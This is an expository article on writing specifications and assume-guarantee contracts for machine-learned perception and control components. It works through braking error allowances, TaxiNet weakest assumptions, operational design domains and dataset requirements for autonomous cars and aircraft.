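# Writing specifications and contracts for machine-learned perception and control components

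## What a specification is and what a learned component lacks

A specification states what a component or system must do, precisely enough that a given behaviour either meets it or does not. Engineers of aircraft, trains and cars write specifications before they build, then check the product against them. A neural network is a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Such networks now process camera images and steer vehicles, but Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers typically train them on labelled data without any formal requirement. Attempts to supply the missing requirement draw on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically,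 and on control theory, the study of how to keep a physical system on course by measuring and correcting it.

### A braking formula and a pedestrian detector

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) studies a minimal automatic emergency braking system for a car, which combines a learned pedestrian detector with a braking controller written in ordinary fixed code.

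For the ordinary code, an engineer can write the required output as a formula. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, derive a suitable one, though they use it to score perception errors. Let v be the car's speed, u the speed of the object ahead, R the distance between them and t the delay between sensing and braking. The constant deceleration that just avoids contact is

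a = (v − u)² / (2 · (R − (v − u) · t))

During the delay the distance shrinks by (v − u) · t, and the car must lose its surplus speed in the distance that remains. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a stationary object 40 m ahead and a delay of 0.3 s, 35.5 m remain and the car must decelerate at about 3.2 m/s². "Command a deceleration of at least a" is a specification. It determines the right answer for every combination of speed and distance, including untested ones. The formula applies only if the car is closing on the object, the object keeps its speed, and some distance remains after the delay.

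The detector receives an image instead of four numbers. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) puts the number of possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power 1,800,000. A specification in the style of the braking formula would have to pick out the pictures that show a pedestrian from their brightness values alone. No such formula exists, and there is reason to doubt that one ever will. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), rules capture human categories such as "pedestrian" only in part, and examples have to supply the rest. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) adds that anyone who could write the condition down would probably not need the network.

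The labelled dataset is usually the only definition of the intended behaviour. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the trained model as a specification learned from data, so a system can behave wrongly even when its code contains no error. A dataset makes a poor specification. As Salay and Czarnecki argue, a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite and may not represent the inputs the system will meet. Dangerous situations are rare, so they are often rare in the data too. Good performance on the training set does not verify the model, because training optimises for that performance. The definition also changes over time. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in automotive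 perception and found that models change faster than the documents, until the written requirements no longer match what the system does.

Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics, remain usable for a learned component. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each group remains usable. With a specification but a network whose inner workings nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. These figures rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of each method, but they suggest that even a partial specification would recover much of ordinary testing practice.

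### What it takes to satisfy a contract

A contract is a specification in two parts. The assumption is what the component may take for granted about its surroundings, and the guarantee is what it must deliver when the assumption holds. For the braking routine, the assumption is that the formula is used within its limits and that the speed and distance readings are correct. The guarantee is the commanded deceleration.

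*Pacti* (2023) gives the standard definition of compliance, under which a component implements a contract if the guarantee G holds whenever the component runs in an environment that meets the assumption A. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes this as A ⇒ G, "A implies G". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a component cannot breach its contract when the assumption is false. Suppose a detector has the contract "in daylight without fog, report every pedestrian within 50 m". Missing a pedestrian at 30 m on a clear day breaches the contract, but no output in fog does, even if the detector misses the same pedestrian. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this explicit by rewriting every contract in an equivalent "saturated" form, whose guarantee is "G holds, or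 A does not".

Anyone can therefore make a bad component compliant by narrowing the assumption far enough. A detector that works only on empty roads at noon satisfies a contract that assumes empty roads at noon, so whoever judges a contract has to read the assumption as critically as the guarantee. In a driving simulator with fog set to 50%, Bennaceur and colleagues found that their detector consistently missed children. They count this as a failure of the detector because such fog is plausible in ordinary use, but they treat a miss in extreme fog as a sign that nobody had stated the visibility limits properly. Whether a miss counts as a component failure thus depends on where the writer drew the boundary of the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a component is meant to work.

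### Why a test score is not yet a specification

Developers usually report how well a detector does on a test set, a collection of labelled images that they kept out of training. If it finds 93% of the pedestrians there, that figure measures its past outputs. It does not define whether the detector must find the child in the next image, so no single miss counts as a breach. It also does not describe how a miss would affect the car's behaviour.

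The second omission matters because errors differ in their effects. Kaul and colleagues observe that mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, penalizes missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. On two public driving datasets, they found that 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical amount of braking or steering. *EPSM* (2025) illustrates the reverse case. A car approaches an intersection and its detector misses the one vehicle about to hit it, yet the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Because this is a single chosen scenario, it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

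Accuracy is still related to safety. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.699 between mean average precision and the collision rate in simulated driving. The paper's own score, which also rewards detections that fully cover the side of an object facing the car, reached 0.925. A developer who picks the detector with the best mean average precision will often pick a safer one, but not reliably. When Bennaceur and colleagues switched to a larger network, precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late for pedestrians at short distance. They attribute this to the extra computing time, 7.22 ms per image instead of 5.62 ms, but that explanation seems weak because a car at 50 km/h covers only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 ms.

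Adding a threshold and a set of conditions helps, because a module can then pass or fail. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a pedestrian emergency braking system built as a demonstrator in a simulator. For objects that the radar places less than four seconds from a collision, one requirement allows the recognition component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. This is a specification, and it has the form of a contract. But it limits a rate over many scenes, so it does not require a correct result on any particular image, and its meaning depends on which scenes are counted.

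### Three places to state a property

A detector or a steering network works inside a closed loop, in which the system senses, estimates, acts, and so changes what it senses next. In the version that Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse, a camera captures an image, and the perception module uses it to estimate the state, which is the true physical situation, such as position and speed. The controller turns the estimate into a command, the vehicle moves, and the camera captures a different image. Engineers have specified properties at three points in this loop.

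A specification can state a property of the network alone. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The network satisfies it if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. The usual example is local robustness, which requires the label to stay the same when each pixel of a known image changes by at most a small amount ε. A solver can sometimes prove this of the trained network for every image within that range, but the proof covers only images close to the known one, and it does not show that the car will stop.

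Such conditions mean more when the inputs are a few physical quantities. In the 2018 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance network for drones whose inputs include the distance and heading of an intruding aircraft. They proved 177 regions of its input space safe, though for 52 of these the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories. For images, *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) found that the field still focused on robustness and called for more expressive specification languages.

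A property can instead relate the true state to the estimate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract that gives, for each true state, the set of estimates on which the controller can act without endangering the system. The module may return only those estimates. For example, a car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead tolerates a larger error than a car at the edge. The SMIRK requirements include a cruder relation of this type, a position error of at most 50 cm for any pedestrian within 80 m. This kind of property limits error based on its physical consequences and needs no formula over pixels, but nobody can prove that a real module satisfies it, because nobody can formally describe which images a given state may produce.

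The broadest option is to specify the behaviour of the whole loop. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives this requirement for an emergency braking system: whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to every object in the environment exceeds a minimum Δ. This expresses the safety concern without defining what a pedestrian looks like. But it gives the people who train the detector no specific target for it, and checking the requirement takes a model of everything in the loop.

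Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the whole-loop property can replace a specification of the learned component. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) argued that a formal specification of the component may be unnecessary. Engineers should instead specify the system from end to end, and an approximate specification could suffice for testing the component. In their later survey, Seshia and colleagues still preferred system-level properties but acknowledged that large systems are too big to verify in one piece, and that verifying them piece by piece requires a contract for each piece. The constraints the group had derived for a network from the system's requirement only showed where to look for failures.

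Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the task into steps. They first check the controller and the vehicle under perfect perception, which exposes faults unrelated to the network. Then they compute what the network's estimates must satisfy for the whole loop to stay safe. This looks like the most promising arrangement, since the system's requirement determines the perception requirement. The remaining step is to show that the camera and the network deliver such estimates, which they call infeasible to prove formally.

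### From the model to the real system

Any proof about a closed loop is a proof about a description of it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on machines that software controls through sensors and actuators. It states a rule for what must hold before such a proof applies to the machine itself. The rule refers to four things. The real system is the physical vehicle with its software, and the real environment is whatever it meets in operation, such as road curvature, lighting and other people. The model is the mathematical description the engineers analysed. The design-time data are the materials they used along the way, which the survey takes to include training sets, calibration logs and pretrained networks.

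The proof concerns the model and the design-time data. The safety claim that people care about concerns the real system in the real environment. Assumptions connect the two, and a single assumption may involve all four ingredients. With w for the real system, e for the real environment, m for the model and x for the data, the transfer rule reads:

(Ĝ holds of m and x) and (A holds of w, e, m and x) ⇒ (G holds of w and e)

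Here Ĝ is the guarantee as proved, G is the corresponding statement about the real world, and A is all the assumptions together. "Assumption" has a broader meaning here than in a component's contract because it also covers the claim that the model is faithful.

The braking example illustrates the rule. Suppose an engineer proves that the modelled car, travelling at 15 m/s, stops in time whenever the detector reports a stationary pedestrian at 40 m. The model includes the 0.3 s delay and brakes that can deliver 6 m/s². On a road so slippery that the car manages only 2 m/s², it needs about 61 m to stop and hits the pedestrian. The proof is correct, but an assumption linking the model to the road was false, so the proof gave no reason to trust the car there. When an assumption is false, the car may still stop in time if the pedestrian is far enough away, but the proof no longer justifies expecting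 it to.

Li and colleagues give the assumption of "no distribution shift" as an example for learned components that involves all four ingredients. The assumption is that observations in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the model. If the car encounters different weather or streets, an error rate from the old data may no longer apply.

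They also require an assumption to be a statement that could be either true or false. This excludes phrases such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. "The road surface allows a deceleration of at least 4 m/s²" would qualify, because a brake test can refute it.

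## Deriving the component's requirement from the system's safety requirement

How accurate a perception module must be depends on what the rest of the system does with its estimates. Bennaceur and colleagues start from Zave and Jackson's rule in requirements engineering that the assumptions about the domain (D) and the specification of the machine (S) must together guarantee the requirement (R), written D, S ⊨ R. With a learned perception module, the engineer knows R, can state D, and has the controller's part of S, and so can solve for the module's part.

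The engineer first writes the system requirement as a condition on the true state, such as "the distance to the obstacle never reaches zero", then fixes a model of how the vehicle moves and the exact rule the controller uses to act on an estimate. The engineer next checks whether the system meets the requirement under perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state. If it doesn't, more accurate perception will not help. If it does, the engineer works out how wrong the estimate can be before the system violates the requirement.

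### A braking example worked by hand

A car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². The perception module estimates the distance 20 times a second. The controller brakes fully as soon as an estimate is 25 m or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. The requirement is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

To stop, the car needs 15² / (2 · 6) = 18.75 m. Between two estimates it covers 15 / 20 = 0.75 m, so the true distance can be just over 25 m at one check and 24.25 m at the next. Under perfect perception the car therefore starts braking at 24.25 m at the latest and stops with 5.5 m to spare. That spare distance is the error allowance. If every estimate is 5.5 m too long, the car begins to brake at 18.75 m in the worst case, which is just enough. In general, with threshold c, speed v, braking deceleration a and f estimates per second, the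 estimate may exceed the true distance by at most

e = c − v² / (2a) − v / f

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) sets up the problem the same way. It uses "buffer" for the gap between the threshold and the stopping distance, and counts the estimates the module is certain to produce while the car crosses it. Here the buffer is 6.25 m, which guarantees eight estimates.

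| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance between estimates | Error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.33 m | 0.50 m | 16.17 m |
| 15 m/s | 18.75 m | 0.75 m | 5.50 m |
| 17 m/s | 24.08 m | 0.85 m | 0.07 m |
| 18 m/s | 27.00 m | 0.90 m | none |

"Accurate to within 5.5 m" is thus a requirement for one speed and one controller. At 17 m/s the allowance is only about 7 cm, which no camera system could be expected to meet, and at 18 m/s the car hits the obstacle even with perfect perception. The allowance also depends on the idealised brakes. If they took 0.3 s to respond at 15 m/s, the car would travel another 4.5 m and the allowance would shrink to 1 m.

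When the allowance is too small, the engineer can change any of the three terms in the rule, and Bennaceur and colleagues describe a repair for each. Changing the specification could mean braking at 30 m instead of 25 m, which restores an allowance of about 5.1 m at 17 m/s. Revising the domain could mean limiting the system to 15 m/s. Refining the requirement could mean accepting a collision at low speed, but someone with the authority to do so has to approve that.

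### Errors in one direction, and errors in a row

The allowance limits only estimates that are too long, because an estimate that is too short makes the car brake early, and it still stops in time. *Perception Simplex* (2022) makes the same point about obstacle detection in general. It concludes that a module that detects a wall does not also have to detect the cars completely hidden behind it, because a vehicle that avoids the wall avoids them too.

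"No collision" is not a sufficient requirement by itself, though, because a module that always reports a distance of zero satisfies it by keeping the car from ever moving. Early or needless braking is also a hazard in traffic. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates it as in some respects worse than a missed pedestrian, because a driver can brake when the SMIRK pedestrian braking system fails to, but can't counteract braking the system has started. SMIRK is required to brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent, and each half of that condition leads to a separate requirement for the network. Kaul and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately for a similar reason. In one of their recordings, a falsely detected object stayed about 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking it called for was persistent, although it never exceeded 1.6 m/s².

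The example also shows how much the timing of errors matters. Suppose that the module normally keeps its overestimates to 2.5 m. That leaves 3 m of the 5.5 m allowance, and each additional frame without a usable estimate uses up 0.75 m. The car can therefore tolerate four consecutive bad frames, even if the module misses the obstacle altogether in all of them. After a fifth, it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. A module that fails on every fifth frame, evenly spaced, therefore meets this requirement despite a failure rate of 20%, while one that fails on five frames in a row once in every 10,000 can cause a collision with a failure rate of only 0.05%.

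Simulations support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision despite a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short enough. Raising the detection rate above roughly 75% brought no further gain. *The missing link* (2021) describes a subtler case, in which repeated errors in an oncoming car's position add up to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the automated car turns left in front of it. A network that processes one frame at a time has no output for such a sequence, so the paper requires an explicit expression linking the probability of the dangerous sequence to the probabilities of single-frame errors. The SMIRK requirements set a simple limit on misses in sequences of five images. In 99% of these sequences, the network may miss any given pedestrian within 80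 m in at most one image. The remaining 1% may contain any pattern of misses.

### Larger systems

Few systems are simple enough to solve in one line of algebra. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes the error takes the worst possible value at every moment, and computes whether a given controller still keeps the system out of its failure states up to a fixed time. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) looks for the whole set of acceptable perception systems. For aircraft collision avoidance, it describes a perception system by three numbers, including the horizontal field of view, and estimates which combinations meet the safety requirement.

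In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta derived contracts by hand for a car on a simulated highway. They divided the requirement "no crash" into contracts for the environment, the perception module and the controller. The perception contract uses an error bound of 2 m, and the controller subtracts those 2 m from the estimated distance before deciding whether to brake. They then used a model checker, a program that searches a model for behaviour that breaks a property, to test whether the contracts together guarantee "no crash". It found a case in which the car passed from a safe distance to an unsafe one without triggering the brakes, apparently because the 1 m safety margin was too small for the model's one-second time step. The distance the car travels in one time step is the v / f term of the braking example.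 They ruled out this case by adding an assumption about the environment, but that assumption failed in 146 of 288 simulated runs, which they attribute to other cars cutting in.

The tested driving agent crashed in 62 of those runs, but the perception module broke its contract in 169. A derived requirement covers the worst case, so a breach often has no consequence. A single bad moment in a run of 30 seconds or more also counted as a breach. The contract was still informative, because the perception module broke it during the final dangerous seconds in 58 of the 62 crashes.

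### From a tolerable failure probability to a miss rate

The figures in a written requirement are not always derived. The SMIRK developers checked their four-second collision threshold against braking distances, but they took the 93% accuracy target from an example in a guidance document and then tested whether it was workable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive such a number.

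The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment gives the learned component a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, or one in 5,000. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², the pilot needs 3 s to react, and the camera must detect the sign from at most 85 m. This leaves a little over a second, in which the network processes 12 images. The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of each other, the probability of failure is

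Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays within the budget up to p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000.

The weak point is the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. Successive frames look alike, so a network that misses a worn sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 makes the system fail in one operation out of ten, 500 times the budget. Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirement and that verification must use realistic image sequences. That defence holds only if the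 engineers also test the budget for whole sequences, because meeting the per-image rate does not guarantee that the system stays within the budget.

### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the derivation for systems that a finite model can describe. Their example is an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The controller then commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

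They divide position and heading into intervals, so that the aircraft has a finite number of states, and model the controller and the aircraft as a diagram of states and labelled steps. With perfect perception, the model checker finds no violation. They then remove perception from the model and compute what it would have to satisfy:

1. Let the estimate take any value at any time, and add an error state that the model enters whenever the aircraft breaks a safety limit.
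2. Hide the commands, so that only true states and estimates remain visible.
3. Work backwards from the error state. If the model can reach it from some earlier state without receiving another estimate, mark that state as an error too, because perception has no further chance to prevent the failure.
4. Merge all states that the same visible sequence can lead to. If any of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
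5. Permit every sequence that the controller and aircraft can never produce, since it does no harm.
6. Delete the error state and every step into it.

The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption. A camera and network satisfy it exactly when the whole system is safe, so a stricter requirement would rule out some safe networks and a looser one would allow some unsafe networks. The computation does not use the network or its training data, so the result applies to any network an engineer might install.

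From this assumption, a second algorithm extracts a list of permitted estimates for each true state. In the coarsest model, with three intervals for position and three for heading, take an aircraft that is 2.7 to 8 m to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. It must turn left at once. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, and only one of them is correct. The other two place the aircraft near the line but pointing right, or to the right but pointing straight ahead. The requirement permits all three. If the aircraft is on the right and really is pointing straight ahead, six estimates are acceptable. One of them places it on the wrong side of the line, and it is harmless because the controller responds by going straight. (A later part of the derivation of perception contracts, learning such sets from images, belongs to the subject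 of error bounds.)

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and recorded how often each true interval led to each estimate. Multiplying their rates shows that, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, TaxiNet gives the correct estimate about 31% of the time but a permitted one about 74% of the time. In the other 26%, the modelled aircraft breaks a safety limit at the next step. The coarse model exaggerates this danger because it treats an aircraft 3 m from the line the same as one 7.9 m away.

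Engineers may want to use the assumption as a runtime monitor, but the system does not know its true state in operation, so another version of the assumption refers only to estimates. This version is stricter, and for some systems no such assumption exists. For the coarse taxiing model it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible network outputs it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop. The probability that TaxiNet violates it approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

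### What the derivation cannot supply

All these derivations assume that someone has already chosen the state variables. In the braking example, the variable is the distance to "the obstacle", which presupposes that there is one and that the car should stop for it. The calculation covers a missed obstacle, since a miss has the same effect as a large overestimate of the distance. But it cannot determine whether the state should include a plastic bag on the road, and it does not cover false detections, because an object that does not exist has no true distance to compare with the estimate. SMIRK uses a different sensor, radar, to establish whether an object exists, and its network has no requirement to meet when the radar finds nothing.

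The derivation also does not define a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and concludes that the specification should probably refer to a "person" to reflect the actual intent. It leaves an unambiguous definition as an open issue. Salay and Czarnecki explain that more careful wording does not help, because of what they call the grounding problem. A pedestrian can be defined in formal logic in terms of legs, arms, a torso and a head, but "leg" is as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian".

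Finally, changing the controller invalidates the derived requirement. If a developer softens the braking from 6 to 5 m/s² for comfort, the allowance at 15 m/s falls from 5.5 m to 1.75 m, and an unchanged module that keeps to 2.5 m is no longer adequate. The taxiing requirement is even more sensitive to such changes, because it permits wrong estimates only where this particular controller responds to them with a safe command. Replacing the network is easier, because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes, engineers do not necessarily have to verify the whole system again if the updated component meets the same contracts and interface obligations. It therefore makes sense to record the controller version next to the requirement and to repeat the derivation whenever the controller changes.

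### The value of a partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki accept that nobody can specify "pedestrian" completely, but argue that engineers should write the strongest partial specification they can and set requirements on the data. A partial specification rules out some outputs and leaves the rest to training, whereas a complete one fixes a single output for every permitted input. For a classifier, a partial specification can consist of a sufficient condition, which identifies clear members of the class, and a necessary condition, which excludes clear non-members. For example, a standing figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, though a person in a wheelchair may not fit that description. An object 8 feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian.

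Some partial specifications do not define the class. An invariant requires the output to stay the same after a certain change to the input: F(g(I)) = F(I), where I is an image, g the change and F the network. For example, moving a pedestrian to another part of the image or adding snow should not alter the classification. An engineer can test this on unlabelled images, though a network that never detects anybody also passes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) offers a formal logic for conditions that extend over several frames. Test engineers can evaluate these conditions on recorded data.

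Other partial specifications use human labels to supply the missing definition. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) calls a detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box around the pedestrian. Like the braking allowance, this is a one-sided condition, and engineers can improve compliance by modifying the boxes after detection instead of retraining the network. In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested something similar for traffic lights, where reading green as yellow may be tolerable but reading it as red is not.

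According to Salay and Czarnecki, such partial knowledge can guide the choice of training and test data, the choice of model, the training itself, the verification of the trained network, and checks on its outputs in operation. They also point out that a stronger requirement is sometimes easier to specify. A system that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian, and engineers can build one using conventional signal processing with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. That is enough for a car that only has to avoid collisions, but not when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which of them is a person.

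## Stating the conditions and data the requirement covers

The braking example gave the perception module an error allowance of 5.5 m but did not specify the weather and roads it applies to. The operational design domain defines these conditions and is part of the contract's assumption. It also determines which images the engineers have to collect, because they can test a learned component only in conditions for which they have images.

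### Writing the domain down

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain from the operational design domain in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole system has to work. The operational design domain refines this list for the learned component and adds parameters that matter mainly to the network, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's if the component cannot perform well enough across the system's full range. In exceptional cases, a range can be wider if that improves the network's performance.

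Take a network that has to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. A small domain for it could look like this:

| Parameter | Permitted values | Number of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | 20 named runways | 20 |
| Lighting | day, twilight, night | 3 |
| Rain | none; up to 2.5 mm/h; 2.5 to 10 mm/h | 3 |
| Sun angle, measured horizontally from the camera's line of sight | 0 to 360 degrees, by day only | 12 |

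The domain excludes rain above 10 mm/h at any time and rain above 2.5 mm/h at night. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 2,160 combinations, but many of them are impossible. The sun angle applies only by day, so lighting and sun angle together have 14 possible values instead of 36. With three levels of rain and 20 runways, that makes 840 combinations. Excluding rain above 2.5 mm/h at night removes another 20, which leaves 820.

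Excluding a condition such as heavy rain makes the network's task easier, but a person or another system must then detect that condition and stop relying on the network. EASA therefore asks for requirements on monitoring the domain in operation, and for experts on both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. A parameter that nobody can determine in flight is of little use in a contract, even if it describes the test data well.

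### From the domain to a collection plan

The engineer turns the domain into a requirement on data by adding a quantity, such as "For each of the 820 combinations, the test set contains images from at least ten approaches, flown on at least five different days." Even ten approaches per combination adds up to 8,200.

The number of images needed depends on the claim in the contract. Suppose the engineers want to be 95% confident that the network misses the runway in fewer than 1% of images for a given combination of conditions. They need 299 independent images with no misses, because a network with a 1% miss rate would have only a 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, chance of achieving that. For 820 combinations, they need about 245,000 images. If they add distance, height, cloud cover and camera blur, with five intervals each, there are 512,500 combinations and they need about 153 million images. A collection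 of 100,000 images would leave at least 80% of those combinations with no images.

Even these figures are optimistic, because images from the same approach are no more independent than the successive frames in Pai's taxiway example. Each approach has a single runway and nearly constant weather and sun angle. If the 100,000 images came from 200 approaches with 500 images each, they would cover only about 200 of the original 820 combinations.

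A common compromise is to cover every pair of values instead of every combination. For the small domain this takes at least 280 approaches, one for each pairing of a runway with a lighting and sun value. The engineers then have no evidence on failures that need three conditions at once, such as a low sun straight ahead on a particular runway when it is wet.

EASA similarly suggests checking whether a dataset is complete by dividing the parameter space into boxes and counting the images in each. It adds that in most cases the assessment also requires extensive expert judgement, and it sets no minimum number of images per box.

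### What the data must satisfy

If the data partly define correct behaviour, they need their own requirements. A defect in the data can leave the test score unchanged or even raise it, so each requirement below comes with a way to detect when it is not met.

**Independent collection.** The images should come from many separate occasions and sources. EASA's list of the origins of error includes data from a single source and a difference between the cameras used in design and in operation. When the images come from too few occasions or sources, the miss rate typically varies much more between approaches than chance would explain. Performance can also drop sharply at the first airport that contributed no data.

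A network can get a high overall score even if it fails completely in one condition. If 100 of 10,000 test images show a low sun and the network misses the runway in all 100, it can still score 99%. Such failures appear only when the engineers report results for each condition separately.

Coverage also conflicts with representativeness. A test set is representative if each condition occurs in it as often as in operation, but covering rare conditions takes more images than their natural share. Suppose a low sun occurs in 1% of approaches but makes up 10% of the test set, and the network misses 20% of runways in low sun and 1% elsewhere. The miss rate would be 2.9% on the test set but about 1.2% in operation. Engineers can cover rare conditions and still estimate the operational rate if they record the miss rate for each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs in operation,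 but they need to know those frequencies.

**Label accuracy.** The instructions given to image labellers contain much of the specification. They determine, for example, whether a runway half hidden by cloud counts as a runway. Random mistakes show up when two labellers disagree, or when an engineer checks the network's supposed errors and finds that the network was right. With 2% of the labels wrong at random, a perfect network would score about 98%. Systematic mistakes are harder to find. If every labeller draws the runway edge two metres too far out, the network learns to do the same and still scores well on the test. Only a comparison with an independent measurement, such as the runway's surveyed position, reveals the error.

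EASA requires three datasets: a training set for fitting the network, a validation set for use during development, and a test set kept for the final verification. For safety-related applications, the test set may not share any data points with the other two. This rule is too weak by itself for video, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. Developers should assign each approach entirely to one set, or each runway if the contract is to cover runways the network has never seen. If the score falls when they divide the data this way, the earlier score partly reflected memorization. A team that tests fifty versions on the test set and keeps the best one has also used that set for development, and the score on a fresh set will probably be lower.

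### What "light rain" leaves open

Suppose two cameras photograph the same runway in 1 mm of rain per hour. A drop on one lens blurs half the runway in the image. The other lens is clean, but the wet runway reflects the sky. Both images belong to the entry "rain up to 2.5 mm/h". If the lens happened to stay clean on every test approach in light rain, the engineers could collect plenty of images for that entry and still not know how the component performs with drops on the lens.

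Adding "drops on the lens" and "wet surface" as parameters could multiply the number of combinations by up to four, and there would always be another detail to add. EASA accepts that some parameters need to be defined by meaning instead of numbers, and that nobody can codify every possible image background. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that regulators have not yet given guidance on tools and methods for defining an operational design domain.

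A contract should therefore record both the parameters and how the engineers collected the images, including which cameras they used, in which months, and how they chose the approaches. Without this record, nobody can judge whether operating conditions still match the test data. If they don't match, keeping an error rate valid requires additional statistical methods.

### Equal scores, different networks

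Even a well-collected test set does not determine how a network behaves on other images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, repeatedly trained the same kind of network on the same data, changing only incidental choices such as the random numbers from which training starts. The networks scored nearly equally on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on stress tests, such as images with altered contrast or added blur. This is called underspecification, meaning that many different networks are consistent with the same data and test score, and which one the developers get depends on chance.

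Later measurements show a similar pattern among networks trained by different methods. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, compared networks that decide whether a small image shows a car. Two of them classified 99.5% and 99.4% of the unaltered images correctly. After contrast changes that people tolerate, one network's accuracy was 98.1% and the other's was 91.3%. An engineer who had seen only the results on unaltered images would have had no reason to prefer either network.

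If behaviour under altered contrast matters, the specification needs a separate requirement for it, because engineers cannot infer that behaviour from the ordinary score. They also have to repeat the contrast tests after every retraining, even when the data and the training program stay the same.

### Using people as the yardstick

A requirement on altered images has to state how large an alteration the network must withstand. Salay and Czarnecki's invariant that added snow should not change the classification gives no limit on the amount of snow. Hu and colleagues, including Salay and Czarnecki, base the limit on human performance, so a change to an image that does not affect people's answers should not affect the network's.

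They looked for relevant image changes using a checklist of 1,470 computer-vision hazards, 954 of which apply to single images. Of 50 image changes in two software collections, 45 matched an entry in the checklist. The experiment used eight of them, namely altered brightness, altered contrast, altered colour balance, colour jitter, defocus blur, frost, compression and random noise. Engineers could use the same checklist to look for parameters missing from an operational design domain.

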